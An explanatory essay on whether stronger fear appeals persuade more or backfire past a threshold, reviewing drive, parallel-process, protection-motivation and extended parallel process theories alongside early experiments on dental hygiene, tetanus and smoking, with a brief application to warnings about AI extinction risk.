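# Whether stronger fear persuades more or backfires past a threshold

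## What the dispute is about

A fear appeal is a message, such as an anti-smoking poster or a road safety film, that describes a danger in order to frighten people into following a recommendation. Whoever writes one has to decide how frightening to make it. For example, a university clinic that wants students to get a flu shot might have two drafts of a leaflet. One mentions a week in bed with a fever, and the other tells of a healthy nineteen-year-old who caught flu and died in intensive care. Both end with the clinic's opening hours and say the shot is free. The dispute is over which draft would bring in more students.

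Researchers have argued since 1953 about whether stronger fear makes a message more persuasive or eventually backfires. Under the linear model, persuasion keeps rising with fear, at least across the range of fear that messages can produce, so a clinic choosing between two drafts of a warning should print the harsher one. Supporters cite meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) such as Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), in which strong fear appeals were more persuasive than weak ones. Under the inverted-U hypothesis, persuasion rises with fear up to a point and then falls, and the harsher draft may already be past that point. The usual explanation for the fall is defensive avoidance, in which people ignore, forget, deny or disparage a message because it is too frightening.

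In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the communication researchers Shu Scott Li and James Price Dillard use the proverb "an apple a day keeps the doctor away" to illustrate the choice of how much fear a message should arouse. The proverb could instead say that the apple keeps away illness, or the grim reaper. Li and Dillard recommend the grim reaper version, the most frightening of the three.

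According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, a prevention group, considers them ineffective. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, list objections that scholars have raised: fear appeals may fail outside the laboratory, may have little effect on behaviour, may backfire, and may be unethical. Experiments on persuasion will not settle the ethical objection, because someone can think it wrong to frighten people even if it works.

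### The parts of a fear appeal

Shen and Dillard (2014), in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion*, divide a fear appeal into a threat part and an action part, usually in that order. The threat part covers severity, or how bad the danger is, and susceptibility, or how likely it is to strike the person addressed. A writer can raise or lower either one without changing the other. Siero and colleagues did this in 1984 with messages about breast cancer, which Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) quote in *Appealing to Fear*. To raise susceptibility, Siero's team added "You also run that risk!" to the statistic that one woman in fourteen develops the disease. To make breast cancer seem more severe, they contrasted it with cancer of the uterus, from which 90 to 95 percent of patients recover, and to make it seem less severe, they used lung cancer, which kills 90 percent.

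The action part concerns efficacy, which also has two components. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action works, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. Bigsby and Albarracín collect examples of messages aimed at each. A tetanus message targeted response efficacy by calling vaccination the single most effective way to prevent the disease. A message about cyber-attacks targeted self-efficacy by telling readers that they could easily protect themselves if they chose safe connections, logged out and used secure passwords. A person can hold one belief without the other. A student may be sure that the flu shot works but be too afraid of needles to get one, or may be willing to get it but convinced that it is useless.

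Some experimenters leave efficacy out of a message, and others deny it. In one study of breast self-examination, women in the low-efficacy group read that the examination was difficult to do and less effective at detecting cancer. Bigsby and Albarracín sensibly distinguish omission from denial. A message that doesn't mention efficacy leaves readers with whatever they already believed, while a denial gives them a reason to give up.

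The literature is persistently ambiguous about whether "fear" means depicted fear or experienced fear. Depicted fear is how frightening a message's content is, regardless of what the audience feels. Experienced fear is the fear a person reports or shows in response. A writer controls depicted fear but can't guarantee that the audience will feel afraid. Shen and Dillard cite a study of public service announcements about HIV and AIDS in which only two-thirds of the fear appeals produced any fear, while three-quarters changed three or more emotions.

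Most experimenters vary how frightening a message is meant to be but never check how much fear people felt. Tannenbaum and colleagues gathered data on 248 separate groups of participants, and the original researchers had measured fear in 71 of them. In those 71, the harsher messages frightened people much more. For the other 177, readers can only assume that they did. So when a harsher leaflet persuades no better than a milder one, either the extra fear did not help or the harsher leaflet did not cause any extra fear.

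### What counts as persuasion

Tannenbaum and colleagues counted attitudes, intentions and behaviour as outcomes. Researchers typically measure attitudes by asking people to rate an action on scales such as wise to foolish, or to say whether they agree with a statement like "I don't like speeding." They measure intentions by asking what people plan to do, for instance whether they will find someone to teach them breast self-examination. They measure behaviour by asking people later what they did or, better, by checking medical records.

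Where a study measured more than one of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged the results into one score. They had some justification, since the measures agreed well in studies that included all three (a reliability of 0.87, where 1 is perfect). But the average lets attitudes and intentions stand in for behaviour, which is harder to change. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, includes only one study with a measure of behaviour. In that study, Sato and Takasaki used a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many people got the vaccine.

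Timing is a further weakness in the evidence. Of the 244 samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues could code the delay, 194 had their outcomes measured on the day of the message. A same-day measurement can record a frightened student's intention to act, but not whether the student later follows through.

### Four possible results

Suppose the clinic now tests mild, moderate and strong versions of its leaflet on separate groups of students, and gives another group no leaflet. Afterwards every student estimates their chance of getting a flu shot this winter, from 0 to 100. The average is 40 for students who got no leaflet, 50 for the mild version, 65 for the moderate version and 56 for the strong version.

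This result is a downturn, meaning that the strong message persuades less than the moderate one. In a backfire, a message leaves people further from the recommendation than no message would, so the strong group would have to average less than 40. Here the strong leaflet still beats no leaflet by 16 points, and a clinic that has no other leaflet should hand it out. If the strong group had averaged more than 65, the result would be a steady rise. An average of exactly 65 would indicate a plateau, a level beyond which added fear makes no difference.

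Downturn and backfire are easy to confuse, partly because researchers' terms vary. Witte, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), sorted the results of earlier studies into linear, curvilinear and "boomerang", which is another word for backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues use "backfire" more loosely. They count a fear appeal as backfiring whenever the people who received it ended up further from the recommendation than the comparison group, which in some studies had read a milder message. By that definition, a strong message that did worse than a mild one would count as a backfire even if both did better than no message.

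Now suppose the clinic can test only two groups, and gives one the mild leaflet and the other the strong one. The averages are 50 and 56. The strong leaflet does better, as the linear model predicts, but these two averages fit all four shapes.

| True pattern | No leaflet | Mild | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 40 | 50 | 53 | 56 |
| Plateau | 40 | 50 | 56 | 56 |
| Downturn | 40 | 50 | 65 | 56 |
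| Backfire | 60 | 50 | 53 | 56 |

The clinic sees only the columns for mild and strong, and each has the same value in every row. The backfire row would fit students who were fairly willing to get the shot until someone lectured them about it. Both leaflets would have put these students off, but the strong one less than the mild one.

A test of the inverted U needs at least three levels of fear because, as Shen and Dillard note, it takes three points to show a curve. Tannenbaum and colleagues add that all three levels must come from the same study. One team's moderate message may be another team's mild one, so researchers cannot construct a curve by combining messages from different studies. Tannenbaum and colleagues also did not count a group given a neutral message, or none, as the lowest level, because they wanted a moderate message that lay between two other frightening ones. Only 21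 of their 248 samples met this standard.

A study must test at least three levels of fear to detect a peak in persuasion, but three may not be enough. If the peak lies above the level of fear in the clinic's strongest leaflet, the clinic will find only a steady rise. Even with three well-chosen levels, the clinic cannot tell whether a leaflet backfired unless some students got no leaflet.

### How large a difference, and how certain

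One team measures intentions from 0 to 100, another measures attitudes from 1 to 7, and a third counts vaccinations. Researchers put such results on one scale by using the effect size d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average.

The clinic's students averaged 40 with no leaflet, 50 with the mild one, 65 with the moderate one and 56 with the strong one. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the strong leaflet's 16-point advantage over no leaflet gives a d of 16 divided by 20, or 0.8. Compared with the mild leaflet, its d is 0.3, and compared with the moderate leaflet, it is −0.45. All three figures are correct, so two people could quote different ones without disagreeing about any fact.

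*It's the Effect Size, Stupid* (Coe, 2002) gives examples of what values of d mean. A value of 0.2 is about the difference in height between 15-year-old and 16-year-old girls in the United States, and 0.8 is about the difference between 13-year-old and 18-year-old girls. At 0.3, the average person in the treated group scores higher than 62 percent of the comparison group. If one person is picked at random from each group, the treated person will have the higher score 58 percent of the time. (Both percentages assume that scores follow a bell curve.) This advantage is modest, and whether it is worth having depends on the cost of the treatment, which is low for leaflets.

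Tannenbaum and colleagues report an average effect of about this size. Comparing more frightening messages with less frightening ones or none, they found d = 0.29, with a 95 percent confidence interval (a margin of error around the estimate) from 0.22 to 0.35. The 95 percent describes how the method performs over many uses, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. If researchers repeatedly calculated such intervals in valid studies, 95 percent of the intervals, on average, would contain the true effect. This does not mean that any particular interval has a 95 percent probability of containing it. According to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a high proportion of the people whom researchers have questioned overstate how certain an interval is.

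The range from 0.22 to 0.35 excludes zero, and by convention researchers call such a result statistically significant. An interval that includes zero needs more careful interpretation. Suppose the clinic repeats its comparison of the strong and moderate leaflets with a handful of students and gets d = −0.1, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.3. This result does not establish a plateau, because the interval is compatible with a sizeable downturn and also with a further rise. Greenland and colleagues warn against treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Good evidence for a plateau would be a narrow interval close to zero, which requires a great many students.

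### Why the question arises for extinction warnings

An extinction warning is a message that advanced AI could kill everyone. People who issue such warnings usually want something from the audience, such as support for regulation or for a halt to development, so the warnings work as fear appeals whether or not their writers think of them that way. The threat is close to the most severe possible, however the warning is worded. It is also hard to give readers a sense of efficacy, because no ordinary reader can make AI safe alone, whereas a student warned about flu can get a shot in ten minutes. If persuasion does peak at some level of fear, extinction warnings are likely candidates for being past it.

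How blunt campaigners should be depends on how persuasion changes as fear increases. If persuasion keeps rising, they should be as blunt as they believe the facts allow. If it levels off, extra bluntness does no harm. If it declines past some point, milder wording would win more support, though a blunt message would still do better than saying nothing. Saying nothing would be better only if the blunt message backfired, leaving support lower than before.

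## Theories that predict a downturn, and theories that do not

The earliest theory of how fear persuades already included a reason why it might stop working. In *Communication and Persuasion* (1953), the Yale psychologists Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley treated fear as a drive, an unpleasant state that pushes people to seek relief, which they can find by dealing with either the danger or the fear itself. Most later theorists kept this idea but disagreed about which response prevails as a message becomes more frightening, and so about the shape of the curve relating fear to persuasion.

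### Relief as a reward

Suppose a student reads the clinic's leaflet about the nineteen-year-old who died of flu, and becomes afraid. Under the drive model, the student tries out thoughts and actions, including the leaflet's advice, until one brings relief. If the student thinks "I can get the shot on Thursday" and feels better, the relief rewards that thought, and the student becomes more likely to repeat it and act on it. The drop in fear persuades the student, so a leaflet has to cause some fear before it can relieve any.

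If the student is still afraid after reading the advice, they keep looking for a way to reduce the fear. Throwing the leaflet away or deciding that flu only kills the old may bring relief. That relief rewards these responses too, and the student learns to avoid the subject. Janis and Feshbach (1953), in *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, used this reasoning to explain why the most frightening of their three lectures on dental hygiene produced no significant change in students' habits. They suggested that a strong appeal is more likely than a mild one to leave tension that the reassuring advice does not fully relieve, and that the audience then wants to ignore the threat or play it down, a response known as defensive avoidance. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, they also described people who stop paying attention and people who become hostile to the speaker.

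The predicted curve depends on how much fear the advice can relieve. If the advice can relieve all the fear, more fear means more relief, and persuasion keeps rising. If it can relieve only so much, persuasion rises up to that limit and then falls. Writers have since used the name "drive" for both curves. *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* (Boster and Mongeau, 1984) uses it for the steady rise and treats defensive avoidance as a rival "resistance" explanation, in which persuasion falls as fear rises. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* (Demirtaş-Madran, 2021) ascribes both the steady rise and the inverted U to drive theory in a single paragraph. A claim that researchers have refuted the drive model is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which curve they tested and whether they compared different people or followed one person's fear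 over time, a distinction that *Threat appeals and persuasion* introduces.

### Janis's family of curves

Janis set out the inverted U explicitly in 1967, and a year later he and Howard Leventhal explained its three parts in a passage that Boster and Mongeau quote. A slightly frightened person dismisses the warning with a blanket reassurance, such as "it won't happen to me." A very frightened person broods on the threat so much that they turn to denial and rationalisation instead of considering the advice. Between these extremes, people take the danger seriously but are still calm enough to accept a sensible precaution.

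Janis thought the best level of fear would vary with the content of the message, the situation and the person, giving a family of inverted-U curves with peaks in different places. The moderate leaflet might push a student who dreads needles past their peak, while even the strong one might leave a relaxed student short of theirs. The source also matters. Shen and Dillard explain that a credible speaker may both cause more fear, because the danger sounds more real, and relieve more of it, because the remedy sounds more reliable.

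### McGuire's two factors

William McGuire's 1968 version comes closest to a mathematical derivation. To be persuaded, a person must take the message in and then yield to it, so the chance of persuasion is the chance of reception multiplied by the chance of yielding. If a student has a 60 percent chance of absorbing the leaflet's argument and a 50 percent chance of going along with it once absorbed, the chance of persuasion is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent.

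Fear affects the two chances in opposite ways. As a drive, it makes people readier to yield. As a cue, it sets off habits such as looking away or getting flustered, which stop the message from getting through. (Boster and Mongeau describe this effect more broadly, as resistance to the recommendations.) Let f stand for experienced fear, from 0 for none to 1 for the most that a message can cause. In the simplest case the chance of yielding is f and the chance of reception is 1 − f, which gives

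persuasion = f(1 − f).

Persuasion, f(1 − f), is zero at f = 0, where everyone takes the message in but nobody yields, and at f = 1, where everyone would yield but nobody takes the message in. It is positive in between. Since f(1 − f) equals 0.25 − (f − 0.5)² and a square is never negative, persuasion has a single peak of 0.25, at f = 0.5.

McGuire assumed exponential curves rather than the straight lines in this example, but the peak arises in the same way. It is not inevitable, though. If fear interferes with reception only half as much, so that reception is 1 − f/2, persuasion rises all the way to f = 1. If reception is 1 − f but half the audience would yield without any fear, so that yielding starts at 0.5 and climbs to 1, persuasion falls from the start.

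| Experienced fear (f) | Simplest case | Fear disrupts reception less | Half would yield anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

In all three cases, fear raises yielding and lowers reception, as McGuire said. Showing that both effects exist therefore doesn't establish that persuasion peaks at an attainable level of fear. That depends on how large each effect is, which the theory doesn't specify. The middle case also looks much like a plateau at high fear, since persuasion gains only 0.03 between f = 0.75 and f = 1.

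McGuire's arithmetic also shows how the same leaflet can make some people more likely to be persuaded and others less likely. In the simplest case, suppose a calm student starts at f = 0.1, an anxious one starts at f = 0.4, and the leaflet adds 0.3 to each. The calm student's chance of persuasion rises from 0.09 to 0.24, while the anxious student's falls from 0.24 to 0.21. Their average chance still rises, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that fear increases persuasion.

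In 1970, Kenneth Higbee proposed an explanation for an inverted U that did not assume a failure of attention. As Boster and Mongeau describe his reasoning, a more frightening message makes the danger seem more severe but less likely. A leaflet that warns of a week in bed is believable but not very alarming, while one that warns of death may leave a healthy student thinking that such things happen to other people. If perceived likelihood falls fast enough as severity rises, their combined effect peaks at a moderate level of fear.

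### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

Leventhal later moved away from the idea that relief from fear drives persuasion. In his 1970 parallel response model, a threatening message can start two processes at once. In danger control, people treat the threat as a problem to solve and look for information about what to do, as when a student looks up the clinic's opening hours. In fear control, they attend to their own feelings and try to quiet them, for example by changing the subject. Each process may interfere with the other.

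Leventhal and his readers have drawn three different predictions from his distinction between danger control and fear control. Shen and Dillard conclude that the most frightened people should be the least persuaded, because fear contributes only to fear control. Sternthal and Craig argued in 1974 for an inverted U, in which both processes are weak at low fear, danger control is stronger at moderate fear, and fear control disrupts danger control at high fear. Leventhal himself, in a passage that Boster and Mongeau quote, expected that "for the most part there will be positive associations between fear and persuasion."

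Leventhal made clear what he expected, but his two processes, danger control and fear control, don't require that result. The same paragraph about a death in intensive care gives readers both a reason to act and a feeling to get rid of, and the model has no rule for how much of each. Rogers complained in 1975 that Leventhal had not specified which features of a message set off which process. Boster and Mongeau go further and call the model unfalsifiable, because it allows every possible result and provides no way to predict when each will occur. That seems right, although later theorists have found the distinction between the two processes useful.

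### Theories of appraisal

Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory gives the emotion of fear a much smaller role and focuses on how people appraise the danger and the remedy. In the 1975 version, beliefs about severity, susceptibility and response efficacy multiply to produce the motivation to protect oneself.

Suppose each belief runs from 0 to 1, and a student rates the severity of flu at 0.5, the likelihood of catching it at 0.4 and the effectiveness of the shot at 0.8. Motivation is the product, 0.16. A harsher leaflet that raised severity to 1 would double it to 0.32. For a student who rates the shot's effectiveness at only 0.2, the same leaflet would raise motivation from 0.04 to 0.08. If the student thinks the shot is useless, motivation is zero with or without the harsher leaflet. Harsher wording therefore helps less when people doubt the remedy, but in this formula it never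 lowers motivation, so the curve has no downturn.

According to Han (2016), in *The Fear Management Model*, later experiments contradicted the rule that all three beliefs multiply, though they supported an interaction between the likelihood of the danger and the effectiveness of the response. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, added self-efficacy as a fourth belief and tested the combination on 153 undergraduate smokers. The smokers read bogus essays that varied how likely and serious the effects of smoking were, how much quitting would help, and how able they were to control their smoking. Rogers's revised theory distinguishes a threat appraisal from a coping appraisal. The rewards of carrying on as before lower the threat appraisal. The costs of the recommended action lower the coping appraisal, so a student might believe everything in the leaflet and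 still stay away because the clinic is across town.

Beck and Frankel went further in 1981 and left fear out altogether. In their theory, persuasion rises linearly with perceived control, which depends on response efficacy and self-efficacy. However, a harsher message can itself reduce perceived control. If a flu leaflet dwells on how the best doctors failed to save a healthy nineteen-year-old, readers may conclude that nothing helps. The leaflet would then persuade less than a milder one, and an experimenter who hadn't measured perceived control could easily mistake the result for defensive avoidance.

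### Witte's turning point

Kim Witte's 1992 extended parallel process model combines Leventhal's two processes with Rogers's appraisals. Witte argued that earlier theories could explain why stronger messages often persuade more but not why they sometimes backfire. Among the vaccination studies that *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers, almost three times as many relied on Witte's model as on protection motivation theory.

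In Witte's model, people appraise the threat first. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and do nothing. Witte's example is radon, a gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 US officials urged some 80 million households to test for it. Tests were simple and cheap, but most people thought the danger was small and did not test.

If the threat seems serious, people go on to appraise efficacy. As long as perceived efficacy exceeds perceived threat, danger control dominates and they follow the advice. When perceived threat is greater, fear control dominates, and they avoid the subject, deny the danger or accuse the communicator of manipulating them. According to Witte, threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines the kind of response.

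Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, calls the crossing point the critical point and calculates which side of it a person is on by subtracting their threat score from their efficacy score. Someone might answer eight questions about AIDS and condoms on scales from 1 to 7, giving 6, 5, 7 and 4 for threat (22 in total) and 2, 1, 3 and 1 for efficacy (7 in total). The difference is −15, so Witte expects denial or avoidance. A second person with the same threat answers but an efficacy score of 23 has a difference of +1, and Witte expects this person to use condoms. A more frightening message that raised the second person's threat score to 25 without changing efficacy would bring the difference to −2 and move this person into fear control as well.

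The turning point therefore depends on efficacy, and Witte draws curves for three levels of it. When efficacy is high, threat never exceeds it, and persuasion rises throughout. When efficacy is moderate, persuasion rises until threat matches efficacy, then falls. When efficacy is low, persuasion falls almost at once. On this reasoning, a gruesome flu leaflet could be well short of the turning point, while even a restrained warning about extinction could be past it.

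For someone writing a message, this suggests working on efficacy before toning down the threat. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl accident, when European governments were assuring people that their own reactors were safe. Only 11 percent of respondents wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 percent wanted to know what measures would protect the public if one happened.

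The subtraction is the weakest part of the model. Han objects that threat and efficacy are different kinds of thing, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense even after converting both to standard scores. Han also objects that researchers have never measured the thresholds at which people switch from one response to another. Another problem is that standard scores measure how far each person is from the sample average, so the differences must average zero. Unless everyone's difference is the same, some people will always come out negative, even if everyone in the sample feels perfectly able to cope. In Witte's two pilot studies, the groups had 20 and 19 people in one and 78 and 67 in the other. Witte rightly presented these studies as preliminary.

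Denial is also hard to detect with this formula. A person who has successfully denied the danger of AIDS will report a low threat, so their reported efficacy may exceed it. The formula will then classify them as controlling the danger.

It can also be difficult to decide which responses count as fear control. Witte gives the example of people who live next to a nuclear reactor and deal with their fear by ignoring the reactor, denying that it could have an accident, or protesting angrily. But for a group campaigning to close the reactor, angry protest is the recommended action, so a message that provoked it would have succeeded. The same is true for campaigners who want the public to protest against AI companies.

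### When defensiveness helps

The theories discussed so far that predict a downturn all treat defensiveness as an obstacle, if they include it at all. Natascha de Hoog, Wolfgang Stroebe and John de Wit argued in 2007 that it can help a message persuade. Shen and Dillard class de Hoog and colleagues' stage model with the theories that leave emotion out, because the model concerns how people process arguments.

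In the first stage, people appraise the threat. Those who feel vulnerable to a severe danger would like the warning to be wrong, so they examine it closely for flaws. If the warning is well made, they cannot dismiss it and have to accept that they are in danger. In the second stage, they appraise the recommended action. They still want to feel safe, so they now hope the action works. They judge the arguments for it less critically and may accept a recommendation that a less worried reader would question.

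A student who can't find anything wrong with the leaflet's account of flu therefore wants to believe that the shot works. The wish to feel safe, which made the student read the first page critically, now makes them read the second page favorably. Under this theory, persuasion should keep rising with threat, provided that the warning is hard to dismiss and recommends something people can do.

De Hoog and colleagues also expected severity and susceptibility (which they call vulnerability) to have different effects. Severity should affect attitudes, because anyone can agree that vaccination is a good idea if flu is a terrible disease. Intentions and behaviour should depend more on susceptibility, because people have little reason to act unless they think they are at risk themselves. If so, a clinic whose students already approve of vaccination would gain more by telling them they could catch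 the disease than by describing a second death from it.

### Which theories could be refuted

A comparison of only two leaflets can't refute the inverted U, because its defenders can place the peak above, below or between the leaflets' fear levels to suit the result. Sutton (1992), in *Shock Tactics and the Myth of the Inverted U*, cites studies of videotapes about smoking and seat belts in which the most frightened viewers had the strongest intentions to act. A defender of the inverted U could still reply that the tapes weren't frightening enough to reach the peak.

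Testing three leaflets helps less if Janis was right that the peak differs from person to person. A moderate leaflet that did worse than both the mild and the strong one should rule out a single inverted U shared by everyone, but not inverted Us with different peaks for different people. Suppose half the students are anxious and have average intentions of 70, 40 and 30 after the mild, moderate and strong leaflets, while the calm half average 30, 40 and 70. The overall averages are then 50, 40 and 50, even though neither group has a dip in the middle.

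Boster and Mongeau tried to rebut the argument that researchers had missed the level of fear at which persuasion peaks. If that were true, they reasoned, persuasion should rise in experiments that went from low to moderate fear and fall in those that went from moderate to high. They found counterexamples in both ranges. When Chu, in 1966, raised fear from moderate to high in messages urging children to take a drug against roundworm, more of them took it. Persuasion fell in two of Janis's own experiments, which Boster and Mongeau judged to have gone only from low to moderate fear.

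This is good evidence against a peak at the same level of fear for everyone. It is weaker evidence against a family of curves with different peaks, since persuasion could peak at a higher level of fear for roundworm than for tooth decay. It also relies on Boster and Mongeau's judgement of which messages were moderate. A theory with a movable peak can be refuted only if its defenders predict beforehand where the peak will be, or at least which way it will move. Defenders of Janis's theory can meet the weaker requirement by predicting, for instance, that anxious people will peak at a lower level of fear than calm ones.

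The steady-rise version of the drive model is easier to disprove. It predicts that harsher wording persuades only by causing fear. If so, the correlation between wording and attitude (a measure of how closely the two go together, from −1 to 1) should equal the correlation between wording and the fear people feel, multiplied by the correlation between that fear and attitude. In Boster and Mongeau's example, those two correlations are 0.3 and 0.7, so the correlation between wording and attitude should be 0.21. A correlation of 0.5 would mean that the wording also persuades people in some other way, and the theory would be wrong or incomplete.

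Witte's model is testable even if nobody can locate the critical point. Experimenters could convince half of their participants that the recommended action works and that they can carry it out, and convince the other half of the opposite. Within each group, some participants would then get a serious warning and the rest an even more frightening one. Witte predicts that the extra threat will raise persuasion in the first group and lower it in the second. Rogers's 1975 formula also predicts a rise in the first group, but a smaller rise or none in the second. If the second group believed they could carry out the action and doubted only that it works, de Hoog and colleagues would expect those who feel vulnerable to accept the recommendation anyway.

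## The first experiments, 1953 to 1970

In Janis and Feshbach's 1953 experiment on dental hygiene, the mildest message persuaded most, and each more frightening one persuaded less. Writers still often trace the inverted U to this experiment. Shen and Dillard, for example, cite it for the idea that both too little fear and too much make a message less persuasive.

### Three lectures on teeth

Janis and Feshbach randomly divided 200 freshmen at Greenwich High School in Connecticut into four groups. Three of the groups heard a recorded 15-minute lecture on tooth decay, with slides. According to *Attitude and Opinion Change*, William Allen's abstract of the paper, the speaker, the facts and the advice were the same for all three groups.

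The lectures differed in how much they discussed the consequences of neglect. *Communications Theories* (Severin and Tankard, 1979) describes the slides. The minimal version showed cavities only in X-rays and drawings, and all its photographs were of healthy teeth. The moderate version had photographs of mild decay and mouth disease. The strong version had realistic photographs of advanced decay and diseased gums, along with talk of pain and bodily damage and remarks addressed to the listener, such as "This can happen to you." The fourth group, the control, heard a lecture on the human eye.

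A week before the lecture and again a week after it, all the pupils answered questions about how they looked after their teeth. The first time, Janis and Feshbach hid these questions in a general health survey. Severin and Tankard reproduce the percentages of pupils who moved towards or away from the recommended habits. The last column shows the percentage who moved towards them minus the percentage who moved away.

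| Lecture | Moved towards advice | Moved away | No change | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 50 | 14 | 36 | +36 |
| Moderate | 44 | 22 | 34 | +22 |
| Strong | 28 | 20 | 52 | +8 |
| Control (the eye) | 22 | 22 | 56 | 0 |

Net change falls by 14 points at each step from the mildest lecture to the strongest, from 36 to 22 to 8. These results fit an inverted U only if the peak lay near or below the fear level of the mildest lecture, which used pictures of healthy teeth. Net change was 0 in the control group, but the rise from 0 to 36 may be due entirely to the lecture's advice about teeth, which the control pupils did not hear, so it may not show that some fear persuades better than none.

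The strong lecture did not backfire. Most pupils who heard it carried on as before, and slightly fewer got worse than in the control group (20 percent against 22). Their net change was 8 points better than the control group's.

These figures are also less certain than their regular pattern makes them look. Assuming equal groups of 50 pupils, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 28-point gap between the minimal and strong lectures runs from just above 0 to 55. The interval for the gap between minimal and moderate is −15 to 43, and for the strong lecture's lead over the control group it is −18 to 34. So there is fair evidence that the strong lecture did worse than the minimal one, but the moderate lecture could actually have been the best of the three. Severin and Tankard go too far in calling the result "definite evidence" that a fear appeal can be too strong.

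A week after the lectures, Janis and Feshbach gave pupils a message disputing the main theme, and the minimal group resisted it best. Stuteville (1970), in *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals*, reports that the message easily persuaded the strong group. Severin and Tankard add that Janis and Feshbach still found differences between the groups after a year.

It is less clear why the strong lecture did badly. Its audience learned the facts as well as the other groups did, which counts against McGuire's suggestion that frightened people fail to take a message in. They rated their lecture as more interesting and of higher quality than the other groups did, but they also disliked it most and complained most about its content. Stern (1970), in *Anticipated Efficacy and Difficulty of Action as Determinants of Reactions to Fear*, reports that when pupils explained their views in writing,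 fewer in the strong group treated the lecture as an authority or used its arguments. This could be defensive avoidance, or the pupils may have seen enough teeth to find the photographs far-fetched. Stuteville favours the second explanation, arguing that high school students know poor brushing rarely has such extreme results.

Fear may still affect which facts people remember. Stern describes a 1954 experiment by Janis and Milholland in which people who heard a strong message about tooth and gum infection remembered more about the dangers, but less about causes and prevention, than those who heard a mild one. This is a problem for communicators because their advice is mostly about prevention.

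Fukada (1984), in *Influence of Topics, Media, Subjects and Criteria on Persuasive Effectiveness of Fear*, tabulated the overall effect of fear in 44 experiments. They include seven on dental hygiene, besides Janis and Feshbach's original, that had appeared by 1970. Stronger fear persuaded more in three of the seven and made no overall difference in the other four, one of which Janis and Feshbach published in 1954. Stronger fear did not persuade less in any of them, which contradicts Stuteville's claim that researchers had successfully repeated the original experiment several times.

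### Tetanus shots

The best-known results in the other direction came from Howard Leventhal's experiments on tetanus. In *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) varied how frightening their message was and whether it gave a general recommendation to get a tetanus shot or a specific plan for getting one. The participants were Yale seniors, and the shots were free.

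Frightened students had a more favorable opinion of the shots and more firmly intended to get one, but the level of fear did not affect whether they did. Receiving the plan made students significantly more likely to get the shot. Still, Leventhal and colleagues concluded that some fear was necessary for students to act. For the flu clinic, this suggests that once a leaflet has caused some concern, directions and opening hours may bring in more students than a second paragraph about intensive care.

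Within five years, Stuteville cited this experiment as one in which strong fear had persuaded more students to take the shots. It had made more students intend to take them, but no more actually did.

Two more tetanus experiments appeared in 1966. The reviewers Stern and Fukada agree that in the first, by Dabbs and Leventhal, stronger fear raised both intentions and the number of shots. Dabbs and Leventhal also varied how painful and how effective they said the shot was, but neither description made any difference. Stern suggests that students already knew the shot worked and that the pain would be brief. Stern lists the second experiment, by Leventhal, Jones and Trembly, among those in which strong fear led to more shots, while Fukada reports an effect only on attitudes. So the tetanus experiments consistently show that fear improves attitudes toward the shot, but their results differ on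 whether it leads more people to get one.

Researchers found much the same split when they returned to dental hygiene. According to Stern's review of experiments by Haefner and by Singer, strong fear improved attitudes and intentions. It also led more people to pick up a dental pamphlet in Haefner's study and a free toothbrush in Singer's. It did not change how people brushed, although Fukada says Haefner's strong-fear message did affect reported behaviour.

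In the largest of these early experiments, *Fear Arousal, Efficacy, and Imminency*, Chu (1966) gave talks about roundworm to 1,204 schoolchildren, in 18 experimental and 2 control groups, and counted how many wanted to take a drug against the worms. More did when the talk made infection sound worse or more likely, and when it described the drug as more effective. Stern notes that Chu did not study whether children went on to take it. Chu also found that the milder appeals held up better against a contrary message, even though they had persuaded fewer children to begin with. Janis and Feshbach had also found milder appeals more resistant to a contrary message in a quite different experiment, and the result matters to anyone whose opponents will respond.

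### Smokers

By Fukada's count, stronger fear had a negative or mixed effect in only four of the 44 experiments. One was Janis and Feshbach's, and the other three were about smoking.

Janis and Terwilliger (1962) interviewed 31 adult smokers about their habits, then gave each a high-threat or low-threat version of a message on cards. According to Stern, the high-threat readers changed their attitudes less and, when asked to paraphrase the message, reproduced fewer of its arguments. Janis and Terwilliger concluded that strong fear motivates people to develop psychological resistance to what they are reading.

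With 31 people split into two groups, the confidence interval around any effect size d extends about 0.7 in each direction, so the true effect could have been anything from small to very large. Because both groups read a threatening message, the difference between them cannot show a backfire.

The case of Leventhal and Watts (1966), in *Sources of resistance to fear-arousing communications on smoking and lung cancer*, is more instructive. Leventhal had already worked with Patricia Niles on messages that advised people both to stop smoking and to have a chest X-ray, some of them with colour films about lung cancer. In the new study the strongest film seemed to do harm, since fewer of the people who saw it had an X-ray than of those who saw a milder version. Yet Stern reports that it also turned smokers further against smoking and strengthened their intentions to cut down. (Fukada's table gives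 no effect on intentions, and effects in both directions on reported behaviour.)

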